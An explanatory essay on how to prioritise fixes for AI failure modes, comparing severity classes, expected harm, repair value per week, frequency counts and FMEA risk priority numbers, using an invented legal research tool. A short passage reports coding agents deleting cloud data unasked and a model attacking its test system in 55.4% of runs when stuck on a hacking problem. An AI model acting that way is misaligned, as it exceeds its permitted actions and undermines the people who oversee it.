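The agent did part of a financial audit, looking for problems such as liabilities missing from a company's accounts. All the data were synthetic. A program generated ten documents for each of 120 fictional manufacturers. For 100 of them, the agent ran once on clean documents and once on a version with a planted error, such as a wrong total or a date out of sequence. For the other 20, it ran once, on clean documents, for a total of 220 runs.

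The researchers deliberately used an unfinished agent with two known faults. It read every document as if it were an invoice, and the component that should have compared documents received nothing to compare. Automatic monitors examined records of the agent's work and produced 10,453 findings. The system sent the 10,210 L3 findings to automatic tracking and the 243 L2 findings to people, which cut the number of findings people had to review by a factor of 43.

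That reduction is weak evidence for ranking by severity. The researchers had given each monitor a severity level in advance, so a finding's level depended on which monitor raised it, and nobody measured how much harm the reported problem would have done. A bug in the simulation also caused 220 of the 243 findings sent to people. The simulator had counted hidden Mac files as documents, and a monitor reported them as missing.

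The monitors also couldn't distinguish runs with planted errors from clean runs, because the agent's basic faults set off the same alerts in both and hid any sign of the planted errors. Boston and colleagues reasonably conclude that developers should start monitoring early and repair such faults before trying to measure subtler mistakes. But the experiment can't show whether severity classes would send the most harmful errors to people first.

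The most important fault may even be in the wrong class. The monitor that detected the invoice problem produced 10,057 of the findings, all of which were classed as marginal and sent to automatic tracking. Yet this fault helped to hide every planted error, which seems much closer to the L2 description of results that "miss significant findings".

### Frequent errors of moderate severity

Severity-first ranking can leave common, moderate errors unfixed even when they do more harm in total. In 10,000 answers from the legal research tool, lawyers would miss about 2 fabrications and 42 echoed misconceptions. At 1,000 units of harm each, the fabrications would do 2,000 units of harm, while the misconceptions, at 100 units each, would do 4,200.

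This objection applies most to strict ordering, which doesn't say when a team can move on to the next type of error. A language model may never stop fabricating entirely, so a team that followed the rule strictly might never start fixing misconception echoing.

Defenders of severity-first ranking can reply that each class should have a frequency limit, as in aviation. Suppose the team sets these limits, which are invented like the rest of the example:

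| Failure mode | Errors per 10,000 answers | Limit | Errors as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Misconception echoing | 60 | 20 | 3 |
| Document retrieval error | 300 | 150 | 2 |
| Recall error | 800 | 1,000 | 0.8 |

The team would still fix fabrication first because it is furthest above its limit. If repairs reduced fabrication to 4 errors per 10,000 answers, twice its limit, the team would turn to misconception echoing, which is at three times its limit. Recall errors could wait because they are already within their limit.

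The tables from the military and the car industry offer some of the same protection. MIL-STD-882E assigns a frequent marginal hazard the same risk level as a catastrophic one with a remote probability. Under action priority, document retrieval error would rise from Medium to High if its occurrence rating increased from 7 to 8.

Limits on common errors are also fairly easy to check. In 1,000 graded answers, the team would expect about 30 document retrieval errors at the current rate and 15 at the limit. The limit on fabrication is much harder to check, because the team would need about 15,000 graded answers with no fabrications to be 95% confident of meeting it.

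## Ranking by expected harm and by what a fix would achieve

The harm totals for fabrication (2,000 units) and misconception echoing (4,200) came from multiplying real quantities instead of ratings. A team can do the same calculation for every failure on its list, then work out which fix would remove the most harm for the effort it takes.

### Why use real quantities

Kmenta and Ishii argue in *Scenario-Based Failure Modes and Effects Analysis Using Expected Cost* that FMEA's ratings are ambiguous and that multiplying them is not valid. They propose replacing the ratings with the probability of a failure and its cost.

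Probabilities and costs have units, so arithmetic with them makes sense. An error rate of 60 in 10,000 is three times 20 in 10,000, but a severity score of 6 is not three times a score of 2. The team can also add up the harm from different failures and compare the total with the price of a repair.

A risk score can look like a measure of actual loss without being one. In *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) combine a threat's frequency, severity and other features into a score, which comes to about 2.6 million in an example with a warehouse robot. They caution that their scores "are not calibrated to monetary or physical loss units".

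### The expected harm formula

Suppose a tool gives 10,000 answers. The error rate determines how many of them contain a given error, and the chance of going uncaught determines how many of those errors someone relies on. Each of these does some average amount of damage, so:

Expected harm = error rate × chance the error goes uncaught × average loss when it does

For the imaginary legal research tool, this gives:

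| Failure mode | Errors per 10,000 answers | Uncaught errors | Average loss | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconception echoing | 60 | 42 | 100 | 4,200 |
| Document retrieval error | 300 | 120 | 20 | 2,400 |
| Fabrication | 20 | 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Recall error | 800 | 400 | 1 | 400 |

The total harm is 9,000 units, and misconception echoing causes 47% of it. Recall errors make up two-thirds of all errors but cause only 4% of the harm.

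The average loss must be calculated from uncaught errors alone, since it may differ from the average for all errors. If lawyers check court filings more carefully than internal memos, the errors they miss will tend to be the less harmful ones.

The formula also leaves out the time users lose to errors they catch. Suppose a lawyer loses time equivalent to half a unit of harm on each one. The 400 caught recall errors would add 200 units of harm, and the 18 caught fabrications would add 9. This wouldn't change the ranking here, but it could for a tool that makes many small, obvious mistakes.

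### How engineers estimate expected cost

One failure can end in several ways, so Kmenta and Ishii organise their analysis around scenarios, or chains of causes and effects. Xie (2013), in *A new method for failure modes and effects analysis*, illustrates their approach with an oil leak in a car. The driver stops the car if a warning light comes on and they notice it; otherwise the engine breaks down. Xie objects that Kmenta's work held detection constant, and gives each chain its own probability that someone catches the problem.

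Scenarios help a team to estimate an average loss. Suppose that out of every 100 uncaught fabrications, 60 stay in internal memos and cost 50 units each, 39 come to light in court and cost 1,000 each, and one loses a client's case, at a cost of 58,000. The average is then:

0.60 × 50 + 0.39 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 58,000 = 1,000 units

Spencer and Rhee, in *Cost Based Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, analysed failures in the Next Linear Collider, a proposed particle accelerator with 7,200 magnets, by expected cost. They took failure rates from five years of records at SLAC, an accelerator laboratory. For each failure, they added up the costs of labour, parts and lost running time over the machine's 30-year life.

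Spencer and Rhee expected three cooling hoses to burst each year, each stopping the beam for 7.5 hours. A hose costs only $50 to replace, but at $25,000 per hour of lost beam time, one of the values they used, the bursts would cost almost $17 million over 30 years. Poor contact with a thermal switch could destroy an $11,000 magnet, but they expected this only once in that time, at a total cost of about $124,000. Ranking the two failures by equipment damage alone would put the switch first.

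Spencer and Rhee criticise traditional FMEA teams for not checking that repairs cost less than the failures. Their own main recommendations are to halve the repair time for water-cooled magnets and to run the large power supplies in pairs. They estimate that these changes would limit the lifetime cost of failures to $339 million in the worst case, compared with over $1 billion without them. They don't say what either change would cost.

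### From the largest harm to the best repair

Misconception echoing does the most harm in the legal research tool, but it may not be the best failure to fix first. Suppose the team has one possible repair for each failure, with these invented figures:

| Failure mode | Repair | Share of harm removed | Harm removed per 10,000 answers | Weeks of work | Harm removed per week of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
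| Fabrication | Citation checker | 80% | 1,600 | 2 | 800 |
| Document retrieval error | Index refresh | 50% | 1,200 | 3 | 400 |
| Misconception echoing | Retraining | 30% | 1,260 | 8 | 157.5 |
| Recall error | Further training | 25% | 100 | 5 | 20 |

Fabrication moves from third place to first because software can look up a citation fairly easily. Misconception echoing drops from first to third because fixing it is slow and only partly effective.

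The team should divide by the time a repair takes because a slow repair delays the ones after it. Suppose the tool gives 10,000 answers a week and the team makes one repair at a time. If the team retrains the model first, lawyers wait eight extra weeks for the citation checker, which adds 8 × 1,600 = 12,800 units of harm. If it builds the checker first, they wait two extra weeks for the retrained model, which adds 2 × 1,260 = 2,520 units.

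The same reasoning applies to any two repairs, A and B. Doing A first is better when

(harm A removes) × (weeks B takes) > (harm B removes) × (weeks A takes)

which is the same as saying that A removes more harm per week of work. All four repairs take 18 weeks in total. The order in which the team makes them determines how much harm it avoids in that time:

| Ranking rule | Order of repairs | Harm avoided in 18 weeks |
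|---|---|---|
| Harm removed per week of work | Fabrication, document retrieval, misconception, recall | 47,500 |
| Severity | Fabrication, misconception, document retrieval, recall | 41,680 |
| Expected harm | Misconception, document retrieval, fabrication, recall | 29,000 |
| RPN | Misconception, document retrieval, recall, fabrication | 21,200 |

Without repairs, the tool would cause 162,000 units of harm over the 18 weeks. The first rule necessarily does best, because the comparison uses the quantity it is designed to reduce. Ranking by severity does better than ranking by expected harm only because the most severe failure happens to be the quickest to repair. If the citation checker took a year to build, starting with it would be a mistake.

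Some repairs may not be worth making. Brennan (2017), in *Economic Impact Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, ranks failures by how much a repair would reduce their expected cost, and includes only those whose repair is economically sustainable. For the legal research tool, suppose a unit of harm costs $25, the price of five minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, and a week of engineering costs $5,000. The citation checker would cost $10,000 and save $40,000 per 10,000 answers, so it would pay for itself after 2,500 answers. Further training to reduce recall errors would take 100,000 answers to pay for itself. A small company that expected to replace the model before it had produced that many answers would do better not to fix those errors.

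The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox tested how much it matters to include repair costs in a ranking. His simulations in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets* (2012) compared simple formulas, such as probability × impact, with the best possible use of a fixed budget. The simple formulas sometimes achieved as little as 60% of the possible risk reduction. Ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98–100%, except with the smallest budgets. The problems were artificial and assumed that repairs didn't affect each other, so the percentages may not carry over to a real product.

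Small budgets are an exception because a team has to finish a repair to benefit from it. Suppose the index refresh removed 75% of the harm from document retrieval errors, or 1,800 units, and the team had only three weeks. The citation checker would still remove more harm per week, but it would take two weeks and leave one unused. The refresh would take all three weeks and remove 200 more units than the checker.

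Any harm the repair adds should be subtracted from the harm it removes. If retraining led the tool to challenge 500 correct assumptions in every 10,000 answers, and each challenge did one unit of harm, the net benefit would fall from 1,260 units to 760, or 95 a week.

### Repairs that overlap

A ranked list gives each repair a fixed score, but the value of a repair can depend on which repairs the team has already made. Suppose a second way to reduce fabrication is to make the tool quote its sources word for word. On its own, this would take two weeks of work and remove 60% of the harm from fabrication, or 600 units per week. That would put it second on the list, ahead of the index refresh.

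But once the citation checker is running, only 400 units of harm from fabrication remain. If quotation removed 60% of those, it would achieve 120 units per week and rank below both the index refresh and retraining. If it caught only the fabrications that the checker already catches, it would remove no further harm.

The team can handle this kind of overlap by recalculating the list after every repair. Recalculating won't help when two repairs only work together. For example, refreshing the index may achieve little until the team also changes how the software splits documents into passages. The team should then rank the two repairs as one project, using their combined cost and benefit.

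Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, shows that choosing repairs from the top of a priority list doesn't maximise the benefit when their effects are uncertain and correlated, for example because several could fail for the same reason. He recommends choosing the repairs together, as a diversified portfolio.

Suppose repairs A and B rely on the same database of court cases, which has a 50% chance of being good enough. Each repair removes 2,000 units of harm if it is and none otherwise. Repair C relies on something unrelated and has a 50% chance of removing 1,900 units. All three take equally long, and the team has time for two.

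A team following a ranking would choose A and B, which remove 1,000 units each on average, over C, which removes 950. But A and B together have a 50% chance of achieving nothing. For A and C that chance is 25%, and the average benefit is 1,950 units instead of 2,000. Many teams would accept that small loss to halve the chance of wasting all their work. A team that cared only about the average would still choose A and B, so the case for A and C depends on wanting to avoid bad outcomes.

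### When the losses are guesses

One objection to ranking by expected harm is that nobody knows the losses. Spencer and Rhee could draw on failure records for similar magnets, but according to Xie, Rhee acknowledged that it was hard to extract the useful data from a huge amount of irrelevant material. In car-making, *Cost consequence of failure in failure mode and effect analysis* (2017) used simulations to assign an average cost to each severity rating, based on a model of the costs when an electronic control module fails in service. A company that runs a chatbot usually doesn't find out when a user relies on a wrong answer, let alone how much the user lost as a result.

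But someone who rates misconception echoing 6 for severity is also guessing how bad it is, in a form that is harder to check. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, recommends simple, fully quantitative models, with managers reviewing the results. This approach seems sensible for ranking language model failures too, as long as the team remembers that its estimates are uncertain.

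One way to do so is to use ranges, as Xie does by calculating with intervals. Spencer and Rhee simulated the life of the accelerator's magnets and power supplies 5,000 times, drawing failure rates, repair times and the prices of parts from ranges. They considered an average repair time misleading because repairs of water leaks had taken from 1 to 32 hours. Rhee and Ishii had introduced this way of costing failures in *Life Cost-Based FMEA Incorporating Data Uncertainty*.

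For the legal research tool, suppose an uncaught fabrication does between 300 and 3,000 units of harm on average, and an echoed misconception between 50 and 200. The expected harm is then 600 to 6,000 units for fabrication and 2,100 to 8,400 for misconception echoing. These ranges overlap so much that the team can't tell which failure does more harm.

The team may still know what to fix first. The citation checker removes more harm per week than any other repair as long as the average fabrication causes more than 500 units of harm, half the original estimate. Further training would come first only if the average recall error caused more than 40 units of harm instead of one. This kind of sensitivity test helps the team decide which guesses to research further.

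Sometimes the test shows that a disputed number hardly affects the ranking. The accelerator's planners couldn't agree on the value of an hour of lost beam time, so Spencer and Rhee tried $10,000, $25,000 and $50,000. The total cost depends heavily on this value. But lost beam time makes up nearly all the cost of the most expensive failures, so a higher value raises their costs by about the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

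A team that can't agree on ranges could assign each average loss an order of magnitude (1, 10, 100 or 1,000 units). In the example, only the loss from a document retrieval error would change, from 20 units to 10. Fabrication would then rank above document retrieval error by harm, but the order of repairs would stay the same.

Repair estimates need the same scrutiny, because engineers can be too optimistic about their own projects. If the citation checker took four weeks instead of two and removed only 30% of the harm from fabrication, its benefit would be 150 units per week of work, and it would drop from first place to third.

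Developers also have to decide whose losses should count, which better estimates wouldn't settle. Much of the harm from a chatbot's errors falls on its users, whereas an accelerator laboratory pays for its own broken magnets. A company that counts only refunds, lawsuits and lost customers will get a much lower figure than one that also counts what users lose. Tarum (2001), in *FMERA*, describes a financial version of FMEA as a way of "getting the voice of the stockholder into process decisions". He warns against using it to justify a risk to human safety, or where product safety, company policy or regulation is at issue. A developer of medical chatbots should likewise set a minimum standard of safety first, and use expected cost only to choose among repairs that go beyond it.

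### Averages and rare disasters

A small, regular loss and a rare disaster have the same expected harm if their averages are equal. Suppose one failure costs a company 100 units every month, and another costs 10,000 units in one month out of 100 and nothing in the others. Both cost 100 units a month on average, but only the second could bankrupt a small company.

Conditional value at risk, a measure used in finance, distinguishes the two failures by averaging only the worst outcomes. At the 95% level, it is the average loss in the worst 5% of months. For the steady failure, this is still 100 units. For the rare one, the worst five months in 100 are one with a loss of 10,000 units and four with no loss, so the average is 10,000 ÷ 5 = 2,000 units.

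Value at risk, a simpler measure, would miss this disaster. At the 95% level, it is the loss that the company will not exceed in 95% of months, and that loss is zero for the rare failure.

In the legal research tool, one uncaught fabrication in 100 causes a client to lose a case, which does 58,000 units of harm. The tool produces about two uncaught fabrications per 10,000 answers, so about one in 50 batches of that size would include a lost case. If errors occur independently, fabrication would do about 26,000 units of harm on average in the worst 5% of batches. Misconception echoing would do about 5,600, assuming that each uncaught instance does exactly 100 units of harm. Fabrication, which ranked third by expected harm, therefore ranks first by this measure.

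But the result depends mostly on the figures the team knows least about. If only one uncaught fabrication in 200 lost a case, the figure of 26,000 would fall to about 14,000. A team would need thousands of uncaught fabrications to measure the difference, and by then it would have done enormous damage. The choice of the worst 5% is also arbitrary. A reasonable compromise is to rank repairs by the expected harm they remove per week, but to deal first with any failure whose tail measure exceeds a set limit.

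The calculation for the legal research tool assumes that errors occur independently, which is probably too optimistic. Cox (2009), in *Some Limitations of Frequency as a Component of Risk*, questions the common teaching that risk is frequency times consequence. With software, an average rate can hide that many errors have one cause. If a court overturns an important decision and the index isn't updated, the tool may give the same wrong answer to hundreds of lawyers in a week and then work well for months. The average could still be 300 document retrieval errors per 10,000 answers, but the worst weeks would be far worse than if the errors were spread evenly.

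## Ranking by frequency and product need, as developers often do

Few teams have the loss estimates needed to calculate expected harm. Many developers instead count how often each failure occurs and start with the most common one, unless a rarer failure threatens something essential to the product, such as a bank's compliance with the law. An article in Lenny's Newsletter describes the goal as a "clean and prioritized list of your product's most common failure modes".

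### Error analysis step by step

Developers call this procedure error analysis. Husain and Shankar (2025) describe a version of it in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*. They have taught AI testing to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers and sell a course on it, so they have a commercial interest in the method.

The team first collects transcripts of real use, including any documents the system retrieved and tools it called. Someone who knows the field (a lawyer, for a legal research tool) reads the transcripts and notes what went wrong. Husain and Shankar suggest starting with the first failure in each transcript, because an early mistake can cause later ones.

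Reviewers don't need a list of error types at this stage. Husain and Shankar warn in their longer guide, *AI Evals*, that reviewers with a checklist can overlook problems that aren't on it. Reviewers should also record problems that aren't the model's fault, such as when a support agent tells a customer that an order has shipped but has no way to fetch the tracking link.

The team then groups similar notes into categories and counts the failures in each. It fixes the largest category, collects new transcripts and repeats the process, typically every two to four weeks. Husain and Shankar recommend reading at least 30 transcripts by hand before an AI agent suggests more examples. The review should cover about 100 transcripts, or more if new kinds of failure keep appearing.

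The agent picks varied transcripts, then searches for more cases of the failures the reviewer has already described. This is a good way to discover failures, but the totals no longer reflect how common each one is. A team that wants to rank by frequency should count failures in a separate random sample.

The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng counts failures by component in *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 2* (2025). His example is an agent that writes search queries, runs them, chooses sources and writes a report. To decide what to repair, developers take a sample of poor reports and note which step most often did materially worse than a person would have.

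### Why teams start with counts

Counting errors takes little effort. Husain (2025), in *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, describes work with Nurture Boss, which makes an AI assistant for the apartment industry. The team wrote notes on conversations in a spreadsheet, used a language model to sort the notes into categories, and counted the results. Three categories accounted for over 60% of all problems: awkward conversation flow, failure to hand over to a person, and rescheduling.

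The assistant failed 66% of the time when users gave dates in phrases such as "two weeks from now". The team built tests for these cases and raised the success rate from 33% to 95%. This is a consultant's account of one client, and it doesn't show whether the change led to more apartment tours. But the team found and fixed a serious fault without estimating what a missed tour costs.

Progress is also easier to measure on common failures than on rare ones. With a 66% failure rate, a few dozen tests before and after a fix would show whether it worked.

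Another argument is that frequent small errors drive users away. A lawyer who asks the imaginary legal research tool 50 questions a week would get about four recall errors a week but only one fabrication every ten weeks. Even if each wrong date wastes a few minutes, the lawyer may decide the tool is unreliable and stop using it.

### What moved a risk up the list at IBM

In *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), 35 IBM developers explained how they set priorities. They came from different product teams and built AI agents for uses such as customer support and IT. Each developer first rated how relevant various risks were to their product. The researchers then randomly chose five of the relevant risks, and the developer ranked them and explained the order.

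| Consideration | Developers who raised it (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Quality of the agent's work | 14 |
| Confidence in the system's robustness | 14 |
| Users' willingness to adopt the product | 13 |
| Severity of failures after launch | 12 |
| Compliance with regulations | 11 |
| Business goals and clients' concerns | 9 |
| Difficulty of reducing the risk | 9 |

These figures show how many developers mentioned each consideration, not how much weight they gave it. Most of the considerations led developers to rank a risk higher, but confidence in the system led them to rank it lower. One developer worried less about invented function calls because larger models "don't hallucinate anymore".

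Frequency isn't a separate item on this list, although the quality of the agent's work includes accuracy and consistency. The study is therefore better evidence that developers rank by product need than by frequency. A developer whose agent answered questions about credit cards said that hallucinations there were not "just a silly mistake", because they could break regulations and cost users heavily. Another prioritized the problem of an agent repeating steps, which could frustrate users enough to make the agent unusable. This fits the argument that small errors drive users away, but it is a developer's expectation, not a measurement of users leaving.

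The IBM developers tended to rank a risk lower if it looked easy to fix, whereas ranking by harm removed per week of work favours easy repairs. One developer ranked leaks of proprietary data high because nobody fully understood how to prevent them. Perhaps a risk with a known remedy seemed less worrying. If so, the rankings show what concerned the developers most, and a team that used them to schedule work would postpone easy repairs for no good reason.

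Developers gave little attention to wider effects on society, such as job losses, or to the privacy of end users, although 14 worried about agents leaking confidential or personal information. One developer put off dealing with the risk of an agent exploiting users' trust because it was "much longer along the road map, not right now".

Some risks also had no clear owner. Fifteen developers described limited responsibility for parts that other teams had built or that fell outside their own role. One team's agent relied on a tool with a security flaw, but the team that maintained the tool had other priorities. Even more developers, 22, cited the added engineering work of reducing risks as an obstacle.

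All the participants worked for one company and had already tried to reduce risks in their products, so they were probably more aware of such risks than most developers. Lee and colleagues also relied on what participants said in interviews and didn't check whether the teams then fixed the risks in the order they gave.

### Error rates from OpenAI

Large AI companies can count errors in far more conversations than a small team could read. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart that accompanies the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), gives factual error rates in real use for four models that were current at the time:

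| Model | Claims that were incorrect | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

The share of responses with a major error takes some account of severity, and it can change by a different amount from the share of incorrect claims. The share of incorrect claims was about a quarter lower for gpt-5-main than for o3, but the share of responses with a major error was almost half as high. Shorter answers may explain part of this, since gpt-5-main made fewer correct claims per response.

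The more recent factuality tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead use conversations in which users had reported a factual error. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors on them than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI cautions that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use, so the tests can't show how common an error is. They also leave out conversations in which nobody noticed a mistake.

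OpenAI estimates how often other unwanted behaviour will occur by simulating a model's release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) that most safety tests before release give little evidence of frequency, partly because their questions are unrepresentative. OpenAI instead takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply, has the new model write another, and counts the unwanted behaviour in the new replies (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026). It forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns from GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy.

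The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. On a service with a billion daily messages, behaviour just below that limit would still occur almost 5,000 times a day. For rare but severe risks, OpenAI still relies on targeted tests and on people who deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

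The company also rates the severity of coding agents' misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. In a simulation of work inside OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags at level 3 or above than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Incidents can influence what a company tests. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding test system when it couldn't solve a hacking problem. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs on problems chosen for their difficulty, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

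These publications include error rates and some severity levels, but no rule for deciding which kind of error to fix first. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* states that errors are worse than declining to answer. This could justify training a model to admit uncertainty, but it doesn't help a team decide whether to fix fabrication or recall errors first.

### The legal research tool ranked by count

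Ranking the four failures by frequency gives:

| Failure mode | Errors per 10,000 answers | Share of errors | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall error | 800 | 68% | 4% |
| Document retrieval error | 300 | 25% | 27% |
| Misconception echoing | 60 | 5% | 47% |
| Fabrication | 20 | 2% | 22% |

This order is the exact reverse of the severity order. Rough counts are enough to produce it, since it would stay the same even if every count were off by a factor of 1.5, the typical error in an OpenAI forecast.

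The order depends on how the team groups its notes. If it split recall errors evenly into wrong dates, wrong names and wrong courts, each group would have about 267 errors, and document retrieval error would come first with 300, even though the tool had not changed. As with severity classes, the team should choose its categories in advance, for instance by grouping errors that the same repair would fix.

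Fixing the failures in order of frequency would avoid 15,820 units of harm over 18 weeks, compared with 21,200 if the team ranked them by RPN and 47,500 if it ranked them by harm removed per week of work. Under the frequency ranking, the team would spend five weeks on recall errors, which do little harm, and leave the quick and effective citation checker until last.

These totals leave out customers who give up on the tool, and someone who favors ranking by frequency could object to that. Recall errors would deserve first place only above the sensitivity test's threshold of 40 units per uncaught error, or about three hours and 20 minutes of a lawyer's time. Losing a major customer might cost that much per error. The team could check by asking departing customers why they left.

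A team can correct the ranking more simply by considering product need. Husain and Shankar suggest in *AI Evals* that a team could report failures serious enough to block a release separately from those it can tolerate. A legal research company would presumably put invented cases in the first group. It would then fix fabrication first and the other failures in order of frequency, which would avoid 36,300 units of harm over the same period. Most of that improvement comes from judging how severe the failures are.

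### Errors that are easy to miss

A count includes only the errors that someone notices. Suppose the team relied on complaints, and lawyers reported every error they caught. The team would hear about 400 recall errors and 180 document retrieval errors per 10,000 answers, but only 18 fabrications and 18 echoed misconceptions. The last two would appear equally common, although the tool echoes misconceptions three times as often as it fabricates. Omissions might not appear at all, because a lawyer can't easily notice that the tool left out a case.

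Reading random transcripts avoids this bias if the reviewer can recognise the errors. However, a small sample can still miss rare errors, as Husain and Shankar (2025) acknowledge in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*

The usual reply is that a team can search for rare failures deliberately. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar recommend looking for signs that often accompany a failure, such as repeated attempts or an unusual sequence of tool calls. The legal research team could look up every citation in a database and read only the answers with a citation that didn't match. If this selected 100 of 10,000 answers, those 100 might include all 20 answers with fabrications, while a random sample of 100 would include 0.2 of them on average.

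If the team forgot that it had selected those answers from 10,000, it might wrongly conclude that the tool fabricates something 20% of the time. It should still read some random transcripts, because a targeted search finds only what someone has thought to look for. Artificial questions, such as ones about judges who don't exist, can produce more examples of a known failure, but they can't show how often it happens in real use.

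Better sampling would give the team a more accurate count of fabrications, but fabrications would still rank last at 20 per 10,000 answers. They would move up only if someone judged that one invented case matters more than 40 recall errors.

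## Whether multiplied ratings give a valid ranking

In an FMEA, the team makes a judgement of that kind when it rates severity. A team that gives fabrication a 9 and recall error a 2 has only decided that fabrication is worse, but when it multiplies the ratings, it treats fabrication as 4.5 times as bad, and the ranking depends on that figure. In the worked example, an uncaught fabrication does 1,000 times as much harm as an uncaught recall error.

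Critics have raised this and several other objections to the RPN. Some are very damaging, but others hardly matter for a ranking.

### Numbers that give only an order

*Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) distinguishes three kinds of scale. On an ordinal scale, such as places in a race, numbers show only order. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences mean equal amounts, so addition and subtraction work. A ratio scale, such as weight, also has a true zero, which multiplication requires. Wheeler calls the RPN "nonsense squared" because it multiplies FMEA ratings, which are ordinal.

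If ratings give only an order, the legal research team could replace its severity ratings of 2, 4, 6 and 9 with 1, 3, 6 and 10, because the failures would stay in the same order of severity. Fabrication would then score 10 × 4 × 3 = 120 and recall error 1 × 9 × 7 = 63. Fabrication would move from last place to third, even though the team's judgments had not changed.

Bolder recodings change the ranking even more:

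| Failure mode | Original RPN | Severity recoded as 1, 3, 6, 10 | Severity stretched | Occurrence stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconception echoing | 240 | 240 | 216 | 180 |
| Document retrieval error | 168 | 126 | 126 | 192 |
| Recall error | 126 | 63 | 80 | 630 |
| Fabrication | 108 | 120 | 420 | 70 |

"Severity stretched" uses 1, 2, 3 and 10 for severity, 7 to 10 for occurrence and 6 to 9 for detection. "Occurrence stretched" uses 1, 2, 3 and 10 for occurrence and 7 to 10 for severity and detection. Both keep the order of the failures on every scale, but the first gives the severity-first ranking and the second gives its exact reverse.

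Recoding can't reverse a comparison when one failure rates at least as high as another on all three scales. No pair in the example meets that condition, so the order of the ratings alone isn't enough to rank any of these failures above another.

A sensible team would avoid such codes by using a written scale that ties each rating to a real quantity, such as an error rate. The ranking then depends on how well the ratings match those quantities, and they usually match poorly.

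### Gaps, ties and uneven steps

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) summarises further objections that J. B. Bowles raised in 2003. The RPN is the product of three ratings from 1 to 10, so it ranges from 1 to 1,000 but can take only 120 different values. The highest are 1,000, 900, 810 and 800, and no multiple of 11 can occur.

Gaps don't affect a ranking, which depends only on which number is larger. They matter when a team interprets the distance between two scores or sets a cut-off. *Investigating the Effect of Hospital Infection Control Informatization* describes an RPN above 125 as the conventional trigger for action, while *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* used 100 to keep the number of failures manageable. The legal research team would act on all four failures with a cut-off of 100, but on all except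 fabrication with a cut-off of 125.

Ties are a more serious problem. An RPN of 60, 72 or 120 can come from 24 combinations of ratings. Only 120 scores are possible, so a list as long as the 290 failures that experts found for the Radiation Planning Assistant must contain ties.

Wheeler describes two car faults that both score 360 and would each affect about one vehicle in three. One makes the car unsafe without warning, but engineers have a moderately high chance of catching it before production. The other spoils the fit and finish, and no check can catch it. Even if the engineers missed only 1% of the dangerous faults, the equal scores would make sense only if one dangerous car mattered no more than 100 badly finished ones.

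Bowles also objected that the same small change in a rating can have very different effects on the RPN. With severity listed first, ratings of 3, 8 and 8 give an RPN of 192, as do ratings of 8, 3 and 8. Raising severity by one point increases the first RPN by a third, to 256, but the second by only an eighth, to 216. On the radiotherapy scale, however, raising occurrence from 8 to 9 increases the upper limit on the failure rate from 2% to 5%, so the RPN rises by only 12.5% when the failure may have become two and a half times as common.

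Flaig (2015), in *Rethinking Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, adds that the ratings aren't independent, since a severe scratch is easier to detect than a light one. This objection is weaker, because expected harm also multiplies quantities that can depend on each other, and the result is correct as long as the team averages the loss over only the errors that go uncaught.

### Adding instead of multiplying

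On many rating scales, each step multiplies the quantity being rated. On the occurrence scale from radiotherapy, for example, the failure rate roughly doubles from one rating to the next. Ratings on such a scale behave like logarithms, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities.

Suppose that one step means a doubling on all three scales. A failure with ratings s, o and d then has an expected harm proportional to

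2^s × 2^o × 2^d = 2^(s + o + d)

so the failure with the highest sum does the most harm. Multiplying the ratings would give a different and wrong order.

Some engineers add ranks instead of multiplying them. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, describes how engineers using ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, add ranks for severity, exposure to the hazard and controllability. A sum of 7 leads to the mildest of four safety levels and a sum of 10 to the strictest. Krisper considers this no more valid than multiplying, because the ranks are still ordinal. He also warns against combining a linear scale with a logarithmic one, since a step on each would count the same even if one raised the risk slightly and the other tenfold.

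The legal research tool has a similar problem. Its ratings add up to 19 for misconception echoing, 18 for recall error, 17 for document retrieval error and 16 for fabrication. Fabrication still ranks last, although it does five times as much harm as recall error. Adding the ratings even makes the ranking worse, because it moves recall error above document retrieval error.

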